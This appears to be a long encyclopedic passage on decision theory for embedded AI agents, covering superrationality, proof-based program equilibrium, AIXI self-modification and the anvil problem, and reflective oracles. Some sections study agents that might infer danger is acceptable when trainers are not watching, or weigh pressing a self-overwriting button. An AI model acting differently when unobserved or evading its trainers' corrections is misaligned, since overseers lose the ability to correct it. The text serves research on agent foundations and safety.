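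On an evidential reading, P(s if a) is the ordinary conditional probability of s given a. Let r be the probability that both players act alike, whichever move the agent makes. As before, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5 − 3r, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/6.

An exact copy has r = 1, which is well above this threshold. In Hofstadter's game, mutual defection yields 1 instead of 2, so defecting is worth 5 − 4r and the threshold falls to 5/7, or about 71%. His twenty friends fell short of even this lower threshold. Of the 190 pairs that can be formed from them, only 106, or about 56%, made the same choice.

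A high rate of agreement is not enough by itself to make an evidential reasoner cooperate. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95% of the time will match in about 90% of games, but one stranger's move is no evidence about the other's, so an evidential reasoner will defect. In general, suppose the other player cooperates with probability a when the agent cooperates and b when it defects. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better only if a exceeds b by more than 2/3. The difference is 0 for the strangers and 1 for exact copies.

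Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends the idea to distant civilisations. If a sufficiently similar opponent is more likely to cooperate when one does, and the universe or multiverse is large enough to contain similar reasoners elsewhere, then one has a reason to take the values of some of these civilisations into account in the hope that they do the same.

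Yudkowsky's *Status of Superrationality* (May 2003) restates his Golden Law as advice to choose as if one's decision controlled the output of one's decision procedure, considered as a mathematical object, and not only the behaviour of one's own body. If the procedure outputs cooperation, every machine that runs it cooperates. Ordinary decision theory is the special case in which nothing else in the world runs the procedure or anything similar, so controlling its output amounts to controlling one's own body.

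Yudkowsky presented Dai's formula as a simpler version of the same law. The evidential and decision-procedure rules agree against an exact copy, but they can differ when the players' moves are correlated for a reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose the opponent is a machine that cooperates only with players whose blood test shows a trait that makes people more likely to cooperate. Cooperating is evidence of having the trait, so an evidential reasoner will cooperate if that evidence is strong enough. But the machine does not run the player's decision procedure, and the test result does not depend on what that procedure outputs, so a player following the decision-procedure rule will defect.

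| | Exact copy | Machine set by a blood test |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal rule** | Defect | Defect |
| **Evidential rule** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Decision-procedure rule** | Cooperate | Defect |

### Does the game reward irrationality?

Supporters of cooperation point out that two copies earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky had made this argument to Finney, who disputed it in the message Yudkowsky answered in May 2003. Finney compared the dilemma to Newcomb's paradox, in which a player may take either a closed box alone or that box and a second one. A reliable predictor has already put more money in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. By then, taking both always yields at least as much as taking one, yet players who take only the closed box tend to leave with more. Finney believed most game theorists would say that a choice can earn more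 and still be irrational.

Yudkowsky replied that game theorists had often been slow to recognise that cooperation was rational. He claimed that his rule picks the actions that "any sane non-game-theorist would take", and that these actions come with the highest payoffs. Hofstadter's results count against the claim about non-game-theorists, because most of his friends defected and they were by no means all game theorists. However, they were not playing against copies.

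The LessWrong complaint about hand-picked games can also be raised against the claim about payoffs. The best answer is still that payoffs in the copy game depend on the players' moves, not their decision rules. Two causal reasoners who cooperated by some accident of their shared program would get 3 each, like anyone else, and they get less only because their rule recommends defecting.

This makes the game a fair test of which agents do well in it, but a causal reasoner can accept the result and still defect. He can agree that he would have been better off with a different decision procedure, and add that it is too late to change what is in the envelope on the table.

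Finney suggested one way that even a causal reasoner might take a single box in Newcomb's paradox. Suppose the predictor runs the player's program in advance to find out what it will choose. The player then faces the same decision twice and cannot tell which run it is in. In the advance run, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill it, so a 50% chance of being in that run might justify taking one box. This reasoning doesn't apply to the copy game, because the two programs run side by side and neither move causes the other.

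A causal reasoner has a better opportunity if he can choose, before the game starts, which program will play for him, and the other program can read it. His choice can then causally affect the opponent's move.

### Why simulation does not help

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code.

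A natural strategy is to run the opponent's program, see what it does and respond in kind. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if both players use the strategy, the first has to run the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a move. A faster computer would not help, because the chain of simulations has no end. Raising AIXItl's time limit t would not help either, because AIXItl's own running time rises with it.

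The programs could stop after a fixed number of layers and guess. If each layer copies the move of the layer below it, the guess at the bottom determines the result. A guess of defection makes every layer defect, however many there are.

Having more computing power than the opponent can even be a disadvantage. Suppose one player can run the other's program to the end and learn its move before choosing. If the stronger player is a causal reasoner, it then treats that move as fixed and defects. If the weaker player can work this out from the stronger player's code, it will defect too, and both get 2.

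In the 1980s, J. Howard and R. P. McAfee independently found a simple solution, which LaVictoire and colleagues call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, without running either program, and cooperates only if the two are identical. It therefore defects even against a program that does the same thing but is written differently. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee specified his in the mathematical language of recursion theory, so their programs would have defected against each other.

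### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

Two FairBots both cooperate if each can prove that the other cooperates, and both defect if neither can. Either outcome looks consistent, but Löb's theorem settles which one occurs. The theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ, where □φ is the statement that PA proves φ.

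This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true. Yet by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. For example, if PA proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". Suppose that PA proves ψ. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that ψ is provable, and from these two facts it derives φ. So φ is provable, and by the assumption □φ → φ it is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA can verify this proof too, so it proves φ.

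For the game, let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates with the other, and B the statement that the other cooperates with the first. The proof has five steps:

1. From the programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
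4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof in its search and cooperates. Neither has to run the other, so there is no infinite regress.

The proof depends only on the rule each program follows, so the two programs don't need to have the same text. A FairBot written in BASIC will cooperate with one written in any other language. The two can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share a core strong enough for the argument. LaVictoire and colleagues give the example of one FairBot whose system assumes PA is consistent and another whose system assumes it is inconsistent. The two FairBots cooperate even though their systems contradict each other about arithmetic.

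### An equilibrium of a different game

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a larger game in which two people each submit a program, the programs read each other's code, and the people collect the payoffs. It is still not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself.

Suppose both players have submitted FairBot, so each gets 3, and one considers submitting a different program. If the remaining FairBot finds a proof that the new program will cooperate with it, then the new program does cooperate, provided that PA proves only truths, and its owner again gets 3. If FairBot finds no proof, it defects, and the new program's owner gets at most 2. Neither player therefore gains by switching. Each can reason causally, because submitting a different program changes what the opponent's program reads and how it responds, so the argument doesn't need to assume that one player's move is evidence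 of the other's.

It also partly answers the complaint about hand-picked games. Whatever the opponent, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. LaVictoire and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting.

They designed a second program, PrudentBot, to fix this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition requires a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption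 as an axiom when it checks the second condition. The table shows what each program earns with the payoffs used here.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Its own copy | FairBot in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, which some readers may think unfair. They point out that many things behave like such an opponent, including a cold virus that could mutate into something more harmful but doesn't. People don't return the virus's cooperation by infecting their friends.

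The result gives a causal reasoner a reason not to submit AIXItl when opponents can read the code. AIXItl defects in a single round, so FairBot will not find a proof that it cooperates, and the two would defect against each other. The result does not show that AIXI ought to cooperate in the original copy game, because FairBot follows a fixed rule about proofs and does not maximise expected reward. AIXItl also searches for proofs, but those proofs are about the rewards of its candidate programs, not the opponent's response to AIXItl's own code.

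Even with this result, intelligent agents may not cooperate in practice. If the other person submits a program that always defects, no program can earn more than 2 against it, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the larger game. The programs also need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need an enormous amount of computation. A practical FairBot would search only proofs up to some maximum length. A version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs guarantees cooperation if the limit is high enough, but the search may still take far too long. LaVictoire and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single round.

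### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

Later work weakens the requirement that programs read each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number indicating how different they are. In one example, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no larger than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

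If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers a threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. That player's program now cooperates 80% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 is also visible to the opponent, which cooperates only 90% of the time. The first player's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. As in the game with source code, this is an ordinary causal calculation, because lowering the threshold changes the information available to the opponent.

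Mutual defection is an equilibrium here too. In experiments in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, learning programs that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. Programs partially cooperated when the experimenters first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated opponents.

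## Self-modification: an AIXI agent whose own machine can be changed

An agent whose machine can break or receive a new program has to reason about whether its decision procedure will still be running later, just as an agent playing against its copy has to reason about that procedure running somewhere else. AIXI's formula does not account for such changes. It scores each action as if the same maximisation will choose all later actions and nothing could stop them from taking effect.

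### A button that replaces the agent

In a hypothetical example, AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot and has ten rounds to play. In every round, a safe action earns a reward of 1. In the first round only, the robot can instead press a button that earns 2 and then overwrites the computer's program with one that earns 0 in each of the remaining nine rounds.

If none of AIXI's hypotheses represents the overwriting, the formula assigns the safe action to the nine later rounds whether or not the robot presses the button. Pressing then has a calculated value of 2 + 9 × 1 = 11, compared with 10 for playing safe throughout, so AIXI presses the button and receives a total reward of 2.

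Defenders of AIXI deny that it lacks a hypothesis for changes to its own machine. An anonymous AIXI specialist, replying to critics on LessWrong, described an environment in which one action has the effect of another from step 718 onwards. From then on, AIXI chooses to stretch out the robot's left arm and sees the right arm move. If a program can compute the substitution, the environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight from the start.

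The same construction covers the button. One environment program waits for the press, then runs the new program, P, and sends P's actions to the world in place of AIXI's. Under this hypothesis, the formula still includes the later maxima, but they range over choices that have no effect, so the button gets its true value of 2.

What matters, then, is how much weight this hypothesis has. Let q be its probability, and let the rest go to the hypothesis that the button is harmless. Pressing is worth

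$$2+9(1-q)=11-9q$$

so AIXI leaves the button alone only if q is above 1/9. If the overwriting program is 2 bits longer than the harmless one, q is 1/5, which is enough. At 3 bits the two actions tie, and at 4 bits AIXI presses. Running P takes extra instructions, so an AIXI without relevant experience will probably press. Both hypotheses fit everything that happened before the press, and afterwards AIXI is no longer there to learn from the result.

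The specialist acknowledged that the construction works only if P's actions are computable. It would fail for a button that started a second AIXI with different rewards. The specialist added that computable agents can't understand an incomputable change either. AIXItl has a milder version of the problem, because a replacement AIXItl is computable but too slow for the original's candidate programs to run.

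### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky named a more violent case the "anvil problem". Programmers reward an AIXI robot for scientific exploration, and it drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Critics conclude that AIXI cannot foresee its own destruction. They argue that its hypotheses are programs that produce percepts forever, and that adding programs that halt would hardly help. A halt instruction adds bits to a program, and an AIXI that has never experienced a halt has no data to justify them, so some program that predicts the same past and then continues will always be shorter.

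The specialist saw no real difference between dying and receiving the same blank observation and fixed reward forever, which AIXI can certainly consider. The specialist also pointed out that any learning agent may fail to realise that an anvil is dangerous before it has met one. Humans can make this mistake too. One commenter wrote that, without parental supervision, their own children would have been maimed or killed by it.

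This excuses AIXI's ignorance but doesn't show how AIXI could overcome it. Another commenter suggested a way. Suppose AIXI notices a large computer in the room whose outputs always match its own actions. The robot's arm might respond directly to AIXI's actions or to the computer's outputs. AIXI can test this by tampering with a single output when little is at stake. If the arm follows the altered output instead of the action AIXI chose, AIXI eliminates every program in which its actions move the arm directly. In the simplest remaining programs, smashing the computer stops the arm from moving, and AIXI loses whatever rewards it needed the arm to get. AIXI can learn this without identifying the computer as itself.

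AIXI can therefore learn from evidence that some actions would end its influence, if it also experiences the damage in small, reversible doses, but this evidence is indirect. Critics point out that AIXI might expect its influence to continue by another route, and even expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its body is out of the way. These hypotheses fit all the data AIXI can collect while its computer works, so it can discount them only for their length.

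Programmers could also punish the robot whenever it approaches something dangerous. The critics object that small, temporary punishments give AIXI little reason to expect a permanent loss, and that if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may jump to find out. They add that AIXI may notice a human hand moving towards a punishment button just before each punishment, and infer that the cliff is safe when nobody is watching.

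The specialist was more hopeful. Parents use penalties and even deception to keep children away from dangers, and AIXI, unlike a teenager, explores no more than its expected reward justifies. AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually act almost optimally in every environment, so trainers might keep it away from some actions indefinitely, though the specialist thought this could be very hard over long periods. In the ten-round example, the trainers would have to raise q above 1/9 before the button appears. They might do this by letting the robot press other buttons that disable it for a single round. Punishing it for approaching buttons does not work if AIXI attributes the punishment to the trainers.

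### Death as missing probability

The critics' premise that AIXI's hypotheses never end is mistaken. A program can stop producing percepts without a halt instruction, by computing forever and printing nothing more. For this reason the probabilities that AIXI's mixture ξ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

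$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

Here h is the history so far, a is the action being considered, and the sum runs over all possible next percepts e. Dying means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions.

They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent can therefore avoid death without representing it explicitly. But whether 0 is bad depends on the other rewards. If the button in the ten-round example kills the agent after giving its reward, and the agent knows this, it plays safe, because pressing is worth 2 and playing safe is worth 10. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, playing safe gives −2 per round, or −20 in total, while pressing gives −1 and then 0, so the agent presses. If the probabilities always added up to 1, shifting all rewards by the same amount would not change its choice.

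Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. Such an agent avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some other action has positive value, and it seeks certain death if all rewards are negative. They suggest that designers could use the second case as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down if it became intelligent enough to threaten humans.

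AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from a biased sample, because it observes only its own survival. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one gives a 10% chance of death at every step and the other gives none. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. If they start with equal weight, after 50 steps the risky hypothesis has about 1/194 of the safe one's weight. Yet an agent in the risky environment has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving that long.

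Martin and colleagues show that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk of death along its actual history approaches 0, whatever the true risk is. Its estimate for actions it has never taken can stay high, so an AIXI that starts out wary of anvils may avoid them forever.

This shows that AIXI can represent its own death and act to prevent it, but it does not explain why AIXI would start out wary of the right things. The missing probability comes from programs that happen to stop producing output, and nothing links their stopping to anvils in particular. In the ten-round example, the probability of death after pressing the button would again have to exceed 1/9, and the agent gets no second trial to correct an estimate that is too low.

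### When other agents can inspect the machine

An agent that predicts accurately can still do badly if the world responds to something about it other than its actions. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, demonstrated this with a game in Botworld. Botworld is a simulated grid in which each robot's program is stored in registers, or memory slots, that other robots can read.

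One robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob first commits to the trade. Simulating Rob would take too much computation, so Omega reads only Rob's first eight registers, which must contain a program that waits, drops the $1 cargo and waits again. A short, fixed program can satisfy Omega and collect the $100.

If Rob runs AIXItl, it never gets the $100, however often the game repeats. AIXItl controls only the output register, but Omega inspects the program register, which holds AIXItl's code. Even if AIXItl learned exactly what Omega requires, it could take no action to meet the requirement. Hutter's optimality theorem does not cover this game, because the environments in the theorem receive only the agent's actions.

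A critic could call this game rigged, since Omega demands a particular piece of code. In the MIRI researcher's second game, Omega uses a thermometer instead of inspecting code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats Rob's computer. Omega defects whenever it detects the heat, and then both get 1. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs before every action, so its computer is always hot and it gets 1 per round, even if it never tries to exploit Omega.

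One commenter noted that if a robot always runs hot and usually cooperates, its heat is useless as a warning, so Omega might do better to ignore it. But this strategy would help the robot only against an opponent that adapts, and Omega follows a fixed rule.

Another commenter proposed a repair for the first game. AIXItl would output a complete program for the robot, which would run it to the end and then restore AIXItl from a backup stored outside the first eight registers. AIXItl could then write the program that Omega wants to see, without any change to its mathematics. It still wouldn't know that the robot it programs also runs AIXItl, and an Omega that inspected the backup could refuse to trade. But the repair shows that the original failure came from how the designers connected AIXItl to the robot as well as from how AIXItl chooses.

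A more direct repair would let AIXItl write to its own program register. The MIRI researcher objected that the agent would then no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. After one rewrite, it might no longer have a model of its environment. A commenter expected such an agent to replace itself with something useless almost immediately, because it would start without knowing what rewriting does.

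### Does the output matter at all?

In the button example, AIXI is too confident that its choices will affect the world. Christiano (2011) argued in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a physical agent modelled on AIXI could make the opposite mistake and conclude that its choices have no effect.

Christiano imagined the agent's computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output, in a universe with simple laws. Two models predict everything the agent observes. In the first, the agent's output determines the signal on the output wire, and physics governs everything else. In the second, physics governs the wire too, since the computer is a physical object, and the model ignores the agent's output. The first model needs extra code to locate the wire and override the physics there. He put this at 10,000 bits, which he considered optimistic. The second model would then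 have 2^10,000 times as much weight as the first.

That model gives every action the same value, so it doesn't affect which one the agent picks. Christiano thought the other model was still unlikely to determine the choice, because many models of intermediate length also give the output some strange role. In one of them, the output has no effect unless the agent produces a particular 19-bit string, which earns a large reward. An agent guided by such models would try the string, get no reward, and move on to the next string.

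A commenter objected that every model that rewards a string has a counterpart of the same length that punishes it, so the two should cancel out. But their lengths and effects may not match exactly. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent already gets 0.9, a bonus can add at most 0.1, while a penalty can remove up to 0.9. The strange models could then make the agent avoid certain strings for no good reason.

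Other commenters questioned the 10,000 bits. AIXI's environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, so the actions add nothing to a program's length. If a device repeats the agent's output back to it, a very short program can predict the agent's input by copying the actions, whereas a program that ignores them has to compute them. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe already contains the agent's computer and so produces its actions without further description. Which model is shorter therefore depends on how much code it takes to locate the wire and how much it takes to describe the computer if the rest of the simulation doesn't already include it. Later evidence can't decide between the models for a computable agent, because both always make the same predictions. This doesn't apply to AIXI itself, which is incomputable.

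A practical agent might escape the problem because its computing power is limited. It can easily check that the wire carries its output, but it can't check the rival model, which would require simulating a universe that includes itself. If it treats each unchecked bit on the wire as a coin flip, the rival model loses its advantage after 10,000 such bits. Christiano did not want to rely on this. A sensible agent would give some fixed probability to the rival model being exactly right, and an agent that could observe its own hardware would see physics producing the signal. He also warned that an AI's good behaviour is fragile if it depends on the AI failing to realise something.

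Even an agent that accepted the first model would expect the wire to carry its choices no matter what happened to its computer, so it would have no reason to protect the computer from an anvil. Wyeth and Hutter later formalized some of these arguments about embedded agents.

### Judging one's own replacement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel Machine, an agent that can rewrite its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. It can change any part of itself this way, including the verifier that checks its proofs.

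Yudkowsky thought that the machine, to adopt a new verifier, must prove that whatever the verifier accepts is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this in general about its own proofs. He raised this as a difficulty in a discussion with Goertzel and Dai in October 2004. Dai answered that a new verifier only has to be faster, so the machine need only prove that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one.

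Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it a painful shock, doubling its speed doubles the shocks. To count a faster verifier as an improvement, the machine has to assume that its present verifier works, and it needs a way to do so without running into Löb's theorem again. He suggested a separate test, under which the machine would adopt a new verifier only if the old one would have accepted everything the new one accepts. But the machine could not rewrite this test, which weakens Schmidhuber's claim that the machine is fully self-modifying.

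Dai thought that well-chosen axioms could achieve the same result without changing the design. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do it. A machine may have reason to adopt a shortcut that works most of the time, and he knew of no formal system for proving that such a shortcut is probably worthwhile.

Yudkowsky later returned to the problem with Marcello Herreshoff in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which studies agents that approve the construction of very similar successors. They call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle and describe technical ways to avoid it, but consider the underlying puzzles only partly solved. Being able to represent its own code therefore does not by itself give an agent grounds for trusting a new version of that code.

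### When the world computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary between agent and world in two steps. First they place the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent can propose its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. Then they let the environment run the program as well, so the agent has only as much time and memory as its world provides. The best agent is the starting program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value V, where

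$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ assigns each possible content a probability given everything before it. The function u measures how good the history is, and γ_t is the weight of step t.

Unlike AIXI's formula, this one takes a maximum only once, over starting programs, and ρ determines everything that follows. In the ten-round example, if ρ describes the button correctly, a program that presses it is worth 2 and a program that plays safe is worth 10, so the formula favours playing safe. It would also favour cooperation in the copy game if the world built the opponent from the agent's starting program.

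Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel Machine cannot, even in principle, predict changes to their own source code. The specialist's construction shows that AIXI can often predict the consequences of such a change, because it can represent a world that stops responding to its actions, although it cannot represent the change as a change in how it will choose.

Their definition lacks much of what made AIXI attractive. For every agent, there is an environment that reads the agent's code and gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step, but gives any other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. The definition also does not explain how to find the best starting program or how that program would reason about itself. Orseau and Ring note that the program may or may not deal with self-reference, depending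 on what works best in its world.

The result also depends on ρ, and they admit they know little about the right ρ for the actual universe. They allow ρ to be a broad mixture like AIXI's, but if ρ gives the overwriting hypothesis a probability below 1/9, a starting program that presses the button has the higher expected value, just as in AIXI's formula.

Without a fixed boundary, it is also harder to say what the agent is. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a world like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a block of cells and scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. It may have to dodge moving patterns that would destroy the heart. Both the agent and its heart may move away from the original cells, so the designer has to define a u that detects the heart wherever it goes.

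## Reflective oracles: an AIXI whose hypotheses include its equals

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world but did not explain how it could reason about other agents there that are as powerful as itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, three researchers at MIRI, took up this narrower problem in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015). They kept AIXI's way of learning and choosing but changed its hypothesis class to include the agent. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* motivates the work with the situation in Yudkowsky's test, since AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

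### Why more computing power is not enough

Solomonoff induction has to compute the next symbol under every hypothesis, but some hypotheses are programs that run forever without printing one. No program can identify all of these, so the predictor needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program ever stops. This oracle covers only ordinary programs, and the predictor now consults an oracle, so it is not among the programs it can predict. A stronger oracle would cover it, but a predictor that used the stronger oracle would again be left out.

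No oracle can correctly predict the output of every machine, including machines that consult it, even if it may return anything about machines that run forever. Someone could write a machine that consults the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if the oracle returns 0. The prediction is wrong either way, and the exemption does not help because this machine always halts. The oracle's designer cannot forbid machines to refer to themselves, because a standard theorem shows how to write a program that has access to its own code.

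The same difficulty appears in ordinary games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two deterministic programs that play this game and predict each other perfectly. No pair of moves is consistent with this, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

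### What a reflective oracle returns

A reflective oracle escapes the contradiction by dealing in probabilities and sometimes answering at random. The machines it covers can flip coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a machine M, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "does M output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" The oracle O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, subject to two conditions:

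$$P(M^O(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;P(O(M,x,p)=1)=1$$

$$P(M^O(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;P(O(M,x,p)=0)=1$$

M^O is M running with access to this same oracle, which makes the oracle reflective. If neither condition applies, the oracle may return either answer or randomise between them with any probability. It draws each answer independently, even when a machine repeats a query.

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must return 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. For p from 0.3 to 0.5, it may return either. If a machine always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle has this freedom only when p equals the probability that the machine outputs 1.

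*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. Each machine and input must have a single threshold q. The oracle always returns 1 below q and always returns 0 above it, so it can randomise only at q itself. In the example, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Setting q to 0.4 amounts to dividing the missing probability of 0.2 equally between the two outputs.

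### The contrary machine

Let C be the machine that queries the oracle about whether C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer:

$$C^O=1-O(C,\tfrac12)$$

C needs no input, so x drops out of the query. Let a be the probability that the oracle returns 1. C then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, so a would be 1 and C would never output 1. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return 0 every time, so C would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2. C then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle may randomise.

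Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. The oracle still gives reliable information about C, since it always answers yes to "above 0.4?" and no to "above 0.6?". A machine can narrow down its own probability with a series of such queries, but no finite series establishes that the probability is exactly 1/2, so C cannot use the queries to make the oracle's answers wrong.

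The correct probability can differ from 1/2. Suppose a machine makes the same query about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. By the same reasoning, (1 − a)² must equal 1/2, so the oracle has to return 1 with probability a = 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. If a machine instead outputs whatever the oracle returns about it, the oracle can return 1 every time, 0 every time, or each half the time. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about the same machine and all be correct.

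### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once, and these machines can consult it about one another, so correcting its answer about one machine can change what the others do. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that a consistent set of answers exists by showing that a certain way of correcting the answers has a fixed point, meaning a set of answers that it leaves unchanged.

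1. A candidate consists of two infinite tables of numbers between 0 and 1. One gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each query, and the other gives an estimate, v(M), of the probability that each machine M outputs 1. The candidates need not be consistent yet.
2. The correction for the first table sets the entry for (M, p) to 1 if v(M) is above p and to 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any entry from 0 to 1 is allowed.
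3. The correction for the second table looks one step ahead in M's computation. If M halts, v(M) becomes its output. If M takes an ordinary step, v(M) becomes the estimate for the machine in its new state. If M flips a coin or consults the oracle, v(M) becomes the average of the estimates for the two possible new states, weighted by their probabilities.
4. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some candidate is among its own allowed corrections. The theorem requires the allowed corrections to form a set without gaps, and to behave well when a sequence of candidates approaches a limit.
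5. At a fixed point, following M's computation step by step shows that v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. Together with the rule in step 2, this gives the two conditions in the definition.

Step 4 depends on randomisation. If the oracle had to return a definite answer when v(M) equals p, the only allowed entries would be 0 and 1, and the theorem would not apply. The contrary machine shows that there would then be no fixed point.

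The proof does not show how to find the oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano also give a constructive proof for a finite set of queries whose machines consult the oracle only about that set, and only a limited number of times. They turn the queries into a game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers, so any method for computing Nash equilibria can compute a finite piece of an oracle. For the contrary machine C, the game has three players. The main player earns 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns the probability that C would output 1, given what the second player does. The second player stands in for the oracle's answer. The third plays a version of matching pennies against the second, which forces the second to randomise with the same probabilities as the main player. In equilibrium the main player plays 1 half the time.

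### Reflective Solomonoff induction

With such an oracle, a predictor no longer has to wait for machines that may run forever. For any machine M, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor build a substitute N that halts with probability 1. N queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it uses the answer to change the threshold to 1/4 or 3/4 and repeats the procedure, halving the remaining range each time.

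If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the successive answers are the binary digits of 0.7: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. N outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7. N thus reproduces M's behaviour without running M. If M sometimes runs forever, N produces each output at least as often as M does.

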